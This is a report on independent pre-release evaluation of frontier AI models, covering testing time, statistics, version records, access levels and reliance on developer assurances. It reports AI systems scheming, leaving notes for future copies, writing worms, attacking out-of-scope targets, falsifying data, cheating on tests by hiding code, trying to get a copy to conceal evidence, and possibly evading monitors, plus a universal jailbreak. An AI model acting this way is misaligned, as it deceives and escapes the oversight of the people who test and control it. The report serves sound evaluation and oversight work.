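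Long tasks use up this allowance quickly. When METR tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it allowed 32 million tokens for each attempt at a task. If every attempt used the full amount, the evaluator in this example could make 135 attempts, too few to try each of METR's 170 tasks once. In practice, many attempts would need less. METR saw only modest gains beyond 5 million tokens, and the allowance would cover 864 attempts of that size.

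Suppose an evaluator is looking for a particular failure, such as an agent attacking a computer outside its assigned task, and sees none in *n* runs. If the model fails with probability *p* on each run and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate consistent with that result at 95% confidence. Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the highest rate is about 3/*n*.

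Sixty runs without a failure therefore put the failure rate below about 5%, and 300 put it below about 1%. At 32 million tokens per run, 60 runs would take 32 hours under the cap in the example, and 300 would take 160 hours, more than twice the time available.

Even a rate of 1% can matter. If customers gave the model a million similar tasks a day, it could fail 10,000 times.

A smaller test could easily have missed a problem that the UK institute found in GPT-6 Astra. The institute gave the model hard, simulated hacking challenges. When it did not tell the model whether the internet was off limits, the model attacked targets outside the challenge in 60 of 499 runs. When the institute ruled out internet access more explicitly, this fell to 2 in 500, according to OpenAI. At a true rate of 0.4%, an evaluator that made only 60 runs would have had a 79% chance of seeing no such attacks, and one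 that made 300 runs would have had about a 30% chance.

The 3/*n* bound applies only to the model as the evaluator ran it. If poor elicitation hides a dangerous ability, 300 failed attempts show only that the model rarely succeeds with the tools it had. METR saw a large effect of this kind with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It estimated the model's time horizon at about 2 hours and 40 minutes with its usual software for running agents, but below one hour with OpenAI's Codex software. METR could not run both on exactly the same tasks during its assessment, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

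The bound also doesn't cover tasks that the evaluator did not try. After three hundred attempts at ten tasks, the evaluator knows a lot about those ten, but the model might fail every time on an eleventh. And if the model can recognise a test, it may behave differently there than it does with customers.

Apollo had only three days with GPT-6 Astra but still completed many runs. In a simulated research task, the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. It falsified none in another 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that false data would do, so the formula puts the failure rate there below 0.015%. But at its highest effort setting, the model mentioned in its reasoning that it might be in a test in about half of the samples. Given this awareness and the short window, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about alignment.

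### Longer windows and newer models

Developers object to longer windows mainly because staff have to support the evaluators for longer and the work can delay a launch. The second objection has become stronger as releases have become more frequent. In early 2026, thezvi put the gap between Anthropic's releases at a month or two, so a test of 20 business days could take up half or all of that gap.

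A long evaluation may also end up describing an outdated model, because the developer may continue training it or change its safeguards while the evaluator works. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that findings about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks. A developer might reasonably object to holding back a finished model while outsiders complete a report on an earlier one.

This objection is strong if the evaluator gets only the final version and the developer then has to wait a month, but it is weaker if the evaluator can start earlier. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company published its test results. Six weeks is 30 business days, so an outside evaluator given access at the same time could have completed 20 days of testing without delaying the announcement. Anthropic would have had to accept a higher risk of leaks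 and support an unfinished model.

The evaluator could then use the last few days before launch to repeat selected tests on the release candidate. Developers already do parts of this. OpenAI says it has supported outside tests of early checkpoints since GPT-4, and evaluators of o3 got both early checkpoints and the final candidates. The UK institute tested an early snapshot of Opus 4.6 and later confirmed that its findings appeared to hold for the final model.

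A short retest can catch large changes. Under the cap in the earlier example, an evaluator could repeat 60 long runs in 32 hours. If an update had raised the failure rate from almost nothing to 5%, the evaluator would have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, but would probably miss a rise to 0.5%. The retest also has to cover whatever the developer changed, and the evaluator may not know what that was unless the developer tells them.

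Retests are especially important for safeguards, because developers often change them in response to what testers find. In April 2026, the UK institute found a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5, which worked across many kinds of request, in only six hours of expert work. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem and that other outside testers had confirmed the fix. But the institute could not properly test the final configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*.

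Some evaluation work does not need to fit between a checkpoint and a launch. Brundage and colleagues propose periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's governance and safety culture. Each major release or serious incident would prompt another review, and automated checks would look for changes between reviews. Reviewers would state the conditions under which each finding holds, and the finding would lapse when those conditions changed.

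Evaluators and developers can also save time on administration. Charnock and colleagues recommend adopting shared standards, which would shorten negotiations, and having one member of the developer's staff coordinate the evaluation. They also recommend matching the depth of access to the model. Basic access might be enough for a minor update, while evaluators would need deeper access and more information for a model with a large jump in capability.

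## Establishing which version was tested

A retest is useful only if the evaluator knows which version it tested the first time and what the developer has changed since. This can be hard to work out because developers often use one product name for several things.

"GPT-5" is the name of a product line. OpenAI's system card reports safety results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main". The company's API, the interface through which outside software uses a model, offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". Abraham and Bucknall (2026) point out in *Silent Updates* that the card does not specify which dated version produced the results.

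### What one product name can cover

An evaluator who has "tested the model" may have tested any of four things. The last includes the system prompt, the standing instructions a model gets before the user's first message.

| What the evaluator tests | What the result can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| An early checkpoint | Problems that have appeared in training, while there is time to fix them | How the released model will behave |
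| The final weights | What the released model can do and how it tends to behave | Abilities hidden by its refusals, or how well separate filters work |
| A version without safeguards | What someone could get from the model if the safeguards failed | Whether ordinary users could get it |
| The deployed system, with its filters, system prompt, tools and computing budget | What users can get with those settings | Whether a safe result comes from a weak model or strong filters |

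The difference between the last two matters most when testing for dangerous knowledge. Charnock and colleagues warn that the safeguards on a deployed model can hide how capable it is. Even helpful-only versions can withhold detail, though. When Anthropic tested a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4 in 2025, one task asked for detailed instructions for making influenza virus. About 2% of the transcripts with extended reasoning included a plan to give a less detailed answer to avoid causing harm.

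Results can also mislead in the other direction. The ordinary version of Opus 4 gave harmful answers to some biology prompts. When Anthropic switched on its additional safeguards, they blocked all of those answers. The safeguards improved the product's results without changing the model's weights.

### Apollo's advice on Claude Opus 4

Before releasing Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early snapshot for sabotage and scheming, or covertly pursuing a goal that the model's developers or users do not want. Apollo found that the snapshot used strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. In some runs, the snapshot fabricated legal documents, left hidden notes for future copies of itself and tried to write self-propagating worms. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed, and that the model was not capable enough to cause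 a catastrophe, but still advised against deploying the snapshot "either internally or externally".

Anthropic had seen similar behaviour in its own tests and attributed most of it to the snapshot's readiness to obey harmful system prompts. While investigating, staff found that they had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset that contained such prompts. They restored it and made several other changes to the alignment training, because they did not think the missing data was the only cause. In one of Anthropic's tests, system prompts asked the model to run deceptive products, such as a medical advice app that promoted sham treatments. Early snapshots almost always complied, but the final model did so about as rarely as earlier Claude models.

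However, Anthropic published the system card without Apollo test results for the final model. It inferred from its own similar scenarios that the model would now behave roughly like other deployed models. In the Effective Altruism Forum discussion *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments*, one commenter called it "a strange choice" not to bring Apollo back for the final version.

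Apollo Research later tested the released model, and the results in *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* only partly support Anthropic's inference. When Apollo gave the model a goal without pressing it to succeed, or gave it no goal, the scheming rate was about half that of the early snapshot. When Apollo told the model that nothing else mattered, the rate was not significantly different from the snapshot's. Even the lower rate was above that of every Claude Sonnet model in the comparison.

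Apollo also remained unsure whether its advice had been right or too cautious. It had not known how Anthropic had trained the model or what safeguards the company planned to add. It would now recommend that a developer find the cause of the scheming and do more safety training before deployment. That seems like better advice for an early snapshot, since the developer never intended to sell that version.

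### OpenAI's o3 on FrontierMath

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its reasoning model o3 had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a very difficult mathematics benchmark made by the research institute Epoch AI. Crouse (2025) reported in *OpenAI's o3* that the model scored about 10% in Epoch's own test in April 2025, just after OpenAI released it.

OpenAI had tested a prerelease version, but its test also differed from Epoch AI's in other ways. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists possible reasons for the different results, including OpenAI's use of a more powerful internal scaffold (the software that lets a model use tools and take repeated steps), more computing time and a different set of problems. OpenAI used 180 problems and Epoch used 290.

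Elliot Glazer, a mathematician at Epoch, noted that OpenAI's announcement included two scores for o3, one of 10% or less and one of 25% or more. Epoch's result was close to the lower score. Much of the apparent drop may therefore have come from the settings rather than changes to the model. Glazer did not know how OpenAI got the higher score, but was fairly sure the public could not reproduce it.

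The drop was even larger on ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles, where the same organisation tested both versions. In ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the preview scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. The released model scored 41% at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium effort. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's explanation that the released o3 was a different model, tuned for chat and other products, with less computing available for each question. OpenAI had also included 75% of the ARC-AGI-1 dataset in the preview's training, but had not trained the released model on it directly. Because several things changed at once, an outsider can't tell how much each contributed to the drop.

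Benchmarks also change. In June 2026, Epoch published a corrected FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of its problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. FrontierMath scores from before and after the correction are therefore not directly comparable, even for the same model.

### Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena

LMArena is a public leaderboard where people compare answers from two chatbots and vote for the one they prefer. In spring 2025, Meta's new model Llama 4 Maverick appeared there in second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Meta had tuned this entry for conversation, and voters saw expressive answers full of emojis that the released model did not give. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, Meta had openly labelled the entry as experimental, but many people assumed it was the model they could download.

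LMArena then tested the released version, which ranked below several older models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to AINews. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the leaderboard did not specifically forbid customised versions. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model, and announced new rules.

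Meta had also tested many other versions. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) counted 27 anonymous Meta models on the main leaderboard in March 2025, just before the Llama 4 release, and another 16 on the vision leaderboard. A developer that tests many versions and publishes only the best score will tend to overstate its model's performance. If 27 versions were equally good, random variation in the votes would make the highest score about two standard errors too high on average.

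### Comparable cases from 2026

OpenAI's arrangement for GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest on record from 2026. OpenAI gave METR the final checkpoint, a "railfree" version without safeguards, and a guide to setting up its Codex software. An evaluator with both versions can run the same task on each. If only the railfree version succeeds, the safeguards are probably hiding an ability. If both fail, refusals are probably not the reason. METR's summary does not give separate results for the two versions, so readers cannot make this comparison.

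SecureBio tested two prerelease checkpoints of GPT-5.5 in April 2026, according to miclchen's collection. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final safeguards after OpenAI changed them. Neither the biology results nor the jailbreak results therefore describe the finished product.

Anthropic stated in its system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it had run its evaluations on the final released snapshot. But Abraham and Bucknall found that some of the dangerous-capability scores were the highest from several internal snapshots, including ones without safeguards. Anthropic had used the same method to set the safety level of Opus 4, because some snapshots did better on weapons-related tests and others on hacking or autonomy. Using the highest score is a sensible way to avoid underestimating a danger. However, anyone who repeats the test on the public model should expect a lower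 score, and the difference would not by itself show that Anthropic had made the model safer.

### What the version record should contain

An evaluator can prevent most of this confusion by asking the developer for a short record when access begins, and for an updated copy at release. It should contain:

- the exact identifier of the version, and whether it is an early checkpoint, a release candidate or the final weights
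- the date the developer saved it and the dates the evaluator used it
- which safeguards were on, with refusal training, filters and monitoring listed separately
- the reasoning effort, and any limits on tokens or attempts
- the system prompt, tools and agent software
- every change that the developer made between this version and the released one

The evaluator should also state which version of its own test it used. When METR removed seven faulty tasks from its test of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, its estimate of the model's time horizon rose from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. The estimate for GPT-5 rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models did not change, but only because METR had treated both the same way.

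METR's log for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also shows why the developer has to keep the record up to date. METR received its second checkpoint on 7 November 2025. It learned on 11 November that this was the final checkpoint, and on 12 November that a bug might have affected it and that METR should ideally rerun its evaluations. By 14 November, METR had a preliminary report ready, using results collected after the warning except where it was clearly discussing an early checkpoint. If OpenAI had not mentioned the bug, METR might have published results from a faulty setup as results for the final model.

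### Matching the record to the released product

Outsiders still have to trust that the developer's identifier is accurate. Abraham and Bucknall examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. All nine use versioned identifiers, and seven publish numerical safety results. Only Anthropic identified the exact version it had evaluated by a name that customers can request, and it is only a partial exception because of the mixed scores for Opus 4.7. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering them was the one described in the safety document.

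Some model names are designed to refer to different models over time. DeepSeek kept the name "deepseek-chat" for 19 months while it changed the underlying model through ten documented releases. Dated names are steadier, but parts of the setup around the model can still change. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) sent an identical prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names between March and May 2026 and recorded the code OpenAI attaches to each answer to identify the configuration that produced it. Answers from the steadiest name, a dated version of GPT-4o, carried 37 different codes, and the most common code appeared on only 18.8% of answers.

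An evaluator who sees a new code can't use these codes to confirm that the system has stayed the same. But a new code doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed, because new hardware or server software might also produce one.

Better identifiers are possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a hash, a code calculated from the version's content, so any change to the content produces a different code. For models whose weights are secret, Ristea and Mavroudis suggest using secure hardware to sign each answer together with proof of the exact configuration. AI companies would have to build and run this system, which would be expensive.

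A simpler check, which needs no help from the developer, is to save a set of prompts and answers from the testing window and send the same prompts to the public model on launch day. Large differences would show that something had changed, but a match would not prove that the two systems were identical. The contract should explicitly permit this check, since six of the nine companies have terms that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way.

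### When a change requires a retest

Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers for action when an AI system changes. A large shift in capability or refusals, or a new dangerous ability, would require a full re-evaluation. If behaviour drifted by a smaller but measurable amount, the developer would have to update its documentation. The developer would also have to disclose, within a fixed time, any change to components such as filters, system prompts, tools or computing budgets. Abraham and Bucknall offer only illustrative thresholds, and acknowledge that developers might tune their models to the tests the rules use.

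The first trigger has a practical difficulty before release, because someone has to test the new version to discover whether its capabilities have shifted. It is easier to start from the list of changes. A reasonable rule is that the evaluator should repeat every test whose result depended on something the developer changed:

- After further training, it should repeat a sample of its capability and behaviour tests, and all of any test that had found a serious problem.
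- After a change to filters, it should repeat the safeguard tests, but capability results from a version without safeguards still stand.
- After the developer adds tools or computing time, it should repeat the capability tests, because the model may now succeed where it failed before.
- After a change to the system prompt, it should repeat the behaviour tests.
- After a bug that could have altered the model's answers, it should repeat everything it ran on the affected version.

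If the developer will not say what it changed, the evaluator should treat the new version as untested. Under this rule, Anthropic should have had Apollo's tests repeated on the final Opus 4 before release, because it had changed the training it blamed for most of Apollo's findings.

### The argument from incremental change

An evaluator may not need to start again if a new model is only a small step beyond one it has already assessed. METR relied on this argument for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It had previously concluded that neither GPT-5 nor "incremental" development beyond it was likely to create two risks: AI that makes AI researchers more than ten times faster, and AI that can gather resources, run independently of people and avoid being shut down. METR defined incremental development as an improvement no larger than the one from o3 to GPT-5, with no meaningful change to the model's architecture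 or its access to tools and systems that would affect these risks.

METR first checked that the new model was only slightly more capable than GPT-5. Its time horizon was slightly longer than the 2 hours 17 minutes METR had measured for GPT-5. The task length at which it succeeded 80% of the time was about 30 minutes, compared with 26 for GPT-5. Benchmark scores from OpenAI also showed a mild improvement.

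These tests could have missed something that only OpenAI knew, so METR asked the company for assurances. In summary, OpenAI told METR that:

- it had not artificially suppressed the relevant abilities, or directly trained the model to hide misaligned reasoning
- the measured abilities fitted the trend that it expected from the computing used in training, and it had no particular reason to think the model's reasoning was harder to monitor than METR assumed
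- it knew of no evidence that directly contradicted METR's main results, and had shared any method or internal tool known to improve performance drastically
- it did not rely on the model for critical safety or evaluation work, or let it handle security-critical functions without some human oversight

METR did not independently verify these statements and assumed they were true.

METR then extrapolated past growth six months ahead and calculated a worst-case time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes for OpenAI's models by April 2026. It set 20 hours as a cautious upper bound and judged that even this would be too short for either danger. Anthropic (2025) made a related argument in its pilot risk report, using Claude Opus 4's continuity with past models as evidence against its ability to scheme.

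The argument fails if progress suddenly speeds up, and METR said it could not rule out an algorithmic breakthrough or an especially large increase in computing power. METR also acknowledged that its definition of a small step was partly circular. It defined a small step by how much the model had improved, so it had to measure the new model before it knew whether the argument applied. It said it would in future define such steps by inputs, such as time and computing power.

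A model that deliberately underperformed could also look like a smaller step than it was. METR found no sign of deliberate underperformance in 81 transcripts, but described its evidence as weak. METR used an AI monitor to search most of the transcripts, and in an earlier test that monitor had caught only 79% of artificial examples.

If an evaluator compares each model only with the one before it, a series of small, acceptable changes could also add up to a model that the evaluator would never have accepted as a single change. A fixed limit, such as METR's 20 hours, guards against this because it doesn't change when new models arrive.

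The argument is weakest for behaviour, which can change sharply without any gain in ability. METR applied it only to the two dangers it assessed, and did not assess GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's alignment or the risk of misuse. Leaving a dataset out of training probably made little difference to how well a snapshot of Claude Opus 4 could write code, but it helped make the snapshot willing to assist with planning terrorist attacks when instructed to in a system prompt. Refusals and scheming therefore need to be tested again on the new version, even when the capability results can carry over.

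## What evaluators are told besides getting the model

METR could apply its conclusions about GPT-5 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max only because OpenAI answered questions that no test could settle. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed common terms for what evaluators get, separating how deeply they can examine a model from what the developer discloses about it.

### Depth of access to the model

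With black-box access, an evaluator sends prompts to the model and reads the answers. Charnock and colleagues define this access broadly, including early checkpoints, a helpful-only version, the raw chain of thought and the ability to switch safety filters off. An evaluator can try only a tiny share of the possible prompts, so the results depend on which ones the evaluator thinks of. Black-box methods have also been unreliable at finding backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that only a particular trigger sets off.

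Grey-box access adds a partial view of the model's calculations and some ability to change the model. Evaluators might fine-tune the model on their own data, see how the safety filters score each prompt, or read log-probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each possible next token. If a question has a one-word answer and the model gives the dangerous answer a probability of 0.1%, an evaluator who can only sample answers needs about 3,000 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it once. With log-probabilities, the evaluator can read the figure from a single query. Log-probabilities help less with long agent tasks, which a model can complete or fail in many ways.

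White-box access lets evaluators see and alter all of the model's internals. These include activations, which are the numbers a model computes on the way to an answer, and gradients, which show how small internal changes would affect the output. Evaluators can also train the model towards an objective they choose. These methods can reveal dangerous abilities that prompting misses. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box access on a closed commercial model.

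### Four kinds of information

Charnock and colleagues divide what a developer can disclose into training data, the deployment set-up, internal test results and safety measures. Disclosing each one can prevent a different mistake.

An evaluator who doesn't know what a model was trained on can overestimate or underestimate its abilities. OpenAI trained its o3 preview on 75% of ARC-AGI-1's public training puzzles. The scored puzzles were different, but a tester who didn't know about the training might have overestimated the model's skill with unfamiliar kinds of puzzle. Conversely, if a developer removed virology papers from the training data, a low virology score would give little idea of what the model could do after someone fine-tuned it on those papers.

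The deployment set-up includes the system prompt, tools and permissions. A model may fail to answer a hazardous question because it lacks the knowledge or because its system prompt contains an instruction not to answer. An evaluator who cannot see the prompt might report that the model lacks the knowledge, and a customer who uses a different prompt might then get the answer.

A developer's internal test results can show that an outside evaluator failed to elicit a capability the model has. An evaluator whose 60 attempts at a task all fail might conclude that the model cannot do it. If the developer's staff succeeded with a different prompt, the evaluator's method was at fault.

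Knowing about safety measures can keep an evaluator from overstating a danger as well as from missing one. An evaluator who finds a jailbreak might report that an attacker could use it freely, not knowing that the company's monitoring would close the attacker's account after a few attempts.

Developers can disclose each kind of information in more or less detail. For internal tests, the minimum is yes-or-no statements about the results. Developers can also describe their methods and sample sizes, or share the full reports and transcripts. Transcripts let an evaluator check the developer's interpretation, but they may contain details about particular pathogens or weaknesses in the safeguards.

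### From AL1 to AL3

Charnock and colleagues combine model access, information and time into three access levels. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

| What the evaluator gets | AL1: black-box | AL2: grey-box | AL3: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model access | Queries, checkpoints, helpful-only version, chain of thought, filters on or off | Fine-tuning, sampling controls, log-probabilities, filter responses | All activations and gradients, custom training objectives, direct access to filters |
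| Training data | Topics included and left out, intended behaviour, subjects of fine-tuning | Nothing further | Detailed contents, and how the developer selected them |
| Deployment set-up | System prompt, tools and permissions | Tool configurations and sampling settings | Design of the agent software |
| Internal tests | Statements about results | Detailed methods | Full reports and transcripts |
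| Safety measures | List of measures, design of filters and their measured performance | Nothing further | Filter thresholds, safety training data, rules for employee access |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

Charnock and colleagues summarise AL1, the lowest level, as "minimal information", but it includes the design and performance of the safety filters, which they elsewhere class as substantial disclosure. It also requires 20 business days for testing, longer than any testing window documented for 2025 and 2026. An evaluation can therefore have excellent model access and still fall short of AL1.

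The levels work better as a checklist than as a grade, because a developer may be generous in one row and strict in another. More in one row can sometimes make up for less in another. For example, log-probabilities let an evaluator get a precise result from fewer queries, which helps when time is short. But a full description of the training data will not reliably reveal a backdoor, and an evaluator with three days can make little use of a thousand pages of internal reports.

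Charnock and colleagues think AL2 is clearly feasible for the leading companies. OpenAI and Anthropic have already given the British and American government institutes parts of it, including several versions of their safety filters, the filters' scores and lists of known vulnerabilities.

### The assurance checklist for GPT-5

A developer can support an answer with evidence, such as a training log, or it can offer an attestation, a statement the evaluator cannot check. OpenAI's answers to the "assurance checklist" for GPT-5 in August 2025 were attestations.

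METR needed more than access to the model because a test result supports a conclusion only if certain assumptions hold. METR had measured GPT-5's time horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, which is reassuring only if the model wasn't underperforming on purpose. To check, METR had an AI system review GPT-5's reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), this review helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely, and it caught many cases of cheating. But the review works only if the written reasoning reflects what the model is actually doing, and METR could not tell from outside whether OpenAI had trained the model to write something more presentable.

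OpenAI's answers made METR more confident that neither the measured capabilities nor the monitoring results were misleading. Charnock and colleagues mention one answer, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. Sato listed the checklist's details and exact wording among the redactions. The checklist probably resembled the assurances that METR published three months later for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which covered matters such as hidden reasoning and suppressed abilities.

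If one of the answers was wrong, METR's conclusion could still be true, but it would have less support, and how much less would depend on the answer. For example, if OpenAI had forgotten to mention a tool that doubled GPT-5's time horizon, the true figure would be about four and a half hours. METR later judged that even 20 hours would be too short to pose the dangers it was assessing. GPT-5's true time horizon would have to be nearly nine times METR's estimate to reach 20 hours.

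A wrong answer about the model's reasoning would do more damage. If OpenAI had trained GPT-5 to keep suspicious thoughts out of its chain of thought, METR could not rule out deliberate underperformance by reviewing the chain of thought and finding none. It also could not estimate how far the true time horizon was above the measured one. METR would need to retest the model with other methods, such as fine-tuning it on similar tasks to bring out any abilities it was holding back.

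Wrong answers can also be honest mistakes. Anthropic's staff did not know that an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 had missed a fine-tuning dataset until they investigated its behaviour. If an evaluator had asked them before then whether the snapshot's alignment training was complete, they could have said yes in good faith. An evaluator can reduce this risk by asking who checked each statement and how, and by insisting on evidence for the few statements that the whole conclusion depends on.

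### Three results for GPT-5.6 Sol

For GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR relied on OpenAI for part of the measurement as well as for assumptions. METR detected more cheating than in any public model it had run with the same agent software, which made its estimate of the time horizon unreliable. METR defines cheating as exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a method that the task forbids. In some runs, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the tests it would have to pass. METR noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often a model cheats.

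The time horizon is the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, so the treatment of cheating can change it a lot. Imagine ten runs on 30-hour tasks, with three honest successes, five cases of cheating and two honest failures:

- If cheating counts as failure, the success rate is 30%, which suggests a time horizon below 30 hours.
- If the evaluator discards the cheating runs, three of the remaining five succeed. The rate is 60%, which suggests a time horizon above 30 hours, but from half as much data.
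- If cheating counts as success, the rate is 80%, and the time horizon is higher still.

METR's real estimates came out in the same order, at about 11 hours when it counted cheating runs as failures, 71 hours when it discarded them and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. Discarding them left no data for several informative long tasks, which helps explain why the confidence interval around 71 hours stretched to 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. METR usually counts cheating as failure, but this may underestimate a model that could also have done the task honestly. Counting it as success may overestimate a model that could not, and 270 hours is far beyond the range in which METR considers its tasks reliable.

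Since METR considered none of these figures robust, it relied instead on OpenAI's benchmark scores and the long-term trend to judge whether the model was dangerous. It concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research tasks, and did not believe the model met the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy.

METR's conclusion is less independent than it looks because it relies on OpenAI's scores. METR chose the question and did its own reasoning, but OpenAI produced some of the main evidence and decided which scores to share. If OpenAI had run a benchmark badly or left out an alarming score, METR could easily have repeated the error. OpenAI's assessment and METR's are therefore not two separate measurements. The long-term trend does not depend on OpenAI in the same way, but it helps only if the new model is close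 to the trend, which is partly what testing is meant to check. Outsiders can at least repeat the public benchmarks after release.

METR's conclusions about OpenAI's monitoring depended even more on the company. METR was reassured that OpenAI had caught incidents such as the model's attempts to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence. It reasoned that OpenAI would also catch more serious misbehaviour, such as systematic power-seeking. However, OpenAI could report only what its monitoring had detected. METR acknowledged that future models might learn to evade the monitoring, and that ruling this out would require deep access to OpenAI's internal systems, which an ordinary pre-release evaluation does not provide.

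Outsiders got some of that access later in the year. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks stress-testing OpenAI's internal monitoring. They found new vulnerabilities, which weakens the argument that the monitoring would have caught any serious problem in June, though it doesn't show that OpenAI missed one.

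### Claude models and the limits of testing

METR (2026) had run into a similar problem with Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. METR gave the model 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. The results and a small amount of extra evidence from Anthropic were consistent with ordinary progress. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

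By September, information from Anthropic mattered more. METR (2026) judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers. It based this judgment mainly on Anthropic's answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher, and one test, a constrained competition to train a small language model quickly.

METR's questions had changed too. In its evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while Anthropic was developing it. Testing the finished model can help answer the first question, but an evaluator needs the company's records or staff to answer the second, because it concerns past events inside the company.

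### The Frontier Risk Report and its successor

METR's pilot Frontier Risk Report assessed companies instead of individual releases. Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. The companies also answered questions about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast capabilities were improving.

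METR combined this with system cards, other published research and its own tests of internal and public models. It wrote a private report for each company before the public one. METR organised the evidence by asking whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to cause harm. It found that the companies' internal agents could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments" (groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission), but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to stop them.

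This process has two advantages over a test before launch. METR saw models while companies were using them internally, when some of the dangers it worries about could already arise. The information was also reused when OpenAI updated some of its answers for the evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol. But claims about monitoring were harder to check than claims about capabilities, which METR could compare with its own tests. To check claims about monitoring, someone had to attack the monitoring system. A METR employee had done this for part of Anthropic's system, in a separate exercise that also revealed new vulnerabilities.

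METR's list of risk assessments includes another exercise, from August to October 2026. It appears to have produced METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers only one company and mainly one question. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026), the main finding was that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as fast as a year earlier.

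METR had much more internal information for this assessment than for its test of Mythos 5.2, and it directs readers of the Mythos summary to the later work for its broader view. Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions freely but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might therefore have reached a different conclusion from the same material, but the public cannot check this.

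### Reviewing the developer's argument

An evaluator can also review a developer's safety argument without testing the model again. METR did this in October 2025 when it reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was very low but not negligible. Anthropic gave METR drafts with and without redactions for the *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). When METR (2026) reviewed the equivalent report on Claude Opus 4.6, it thought Anthropic had generally represented its evidence clearly.

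METR was more critical of Anthropic's February 2026 case that its models posed very little catastrophic risk from automating research and development. Part of Anthropic's evidence was an internal survey about how staff used Opus 4.6. METR thought the survey showed little about the overall risk, because the sample was too small and the questions were too coarse and poorly framed. METR's own research had also found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

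METR also found a mistake in the figures. Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as negative, which matters more in a small survey. Anthropic also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly accelerate AI research before automating it completely. A capability test would not have revealed any of these problems, because they were in Anthropic's reasoning and not in the model.

METR published its review in May, three months after Opus 4.6 was released. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion about the model's risk if the report had been its only evidence. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the release, including METR's own evaluations and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Some of this evidence could only have come from releasing the model.

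Anthropic's case also relied on internal research tests and monitoring for signs of acceleration, which it did not publish in full. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* says that METR saw some of this material through other collaborations but did not review whether Anthropic was right to leave it out.

For the next report, in August 2026, METR had a private version and extensive internal data. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but it thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The disagreement is useful to have on record because such a threshold is meant to prompt action while the risk is still low.

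Other reviewers had much less information. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) used only Anthropic's internal version of the same August report for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, which they described as relatively lightweight. Reviewers with that level of access can check whether the conclusions follow from the evidence presented, but they can't easily tell whether the company left something out.

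### The case for white-box access

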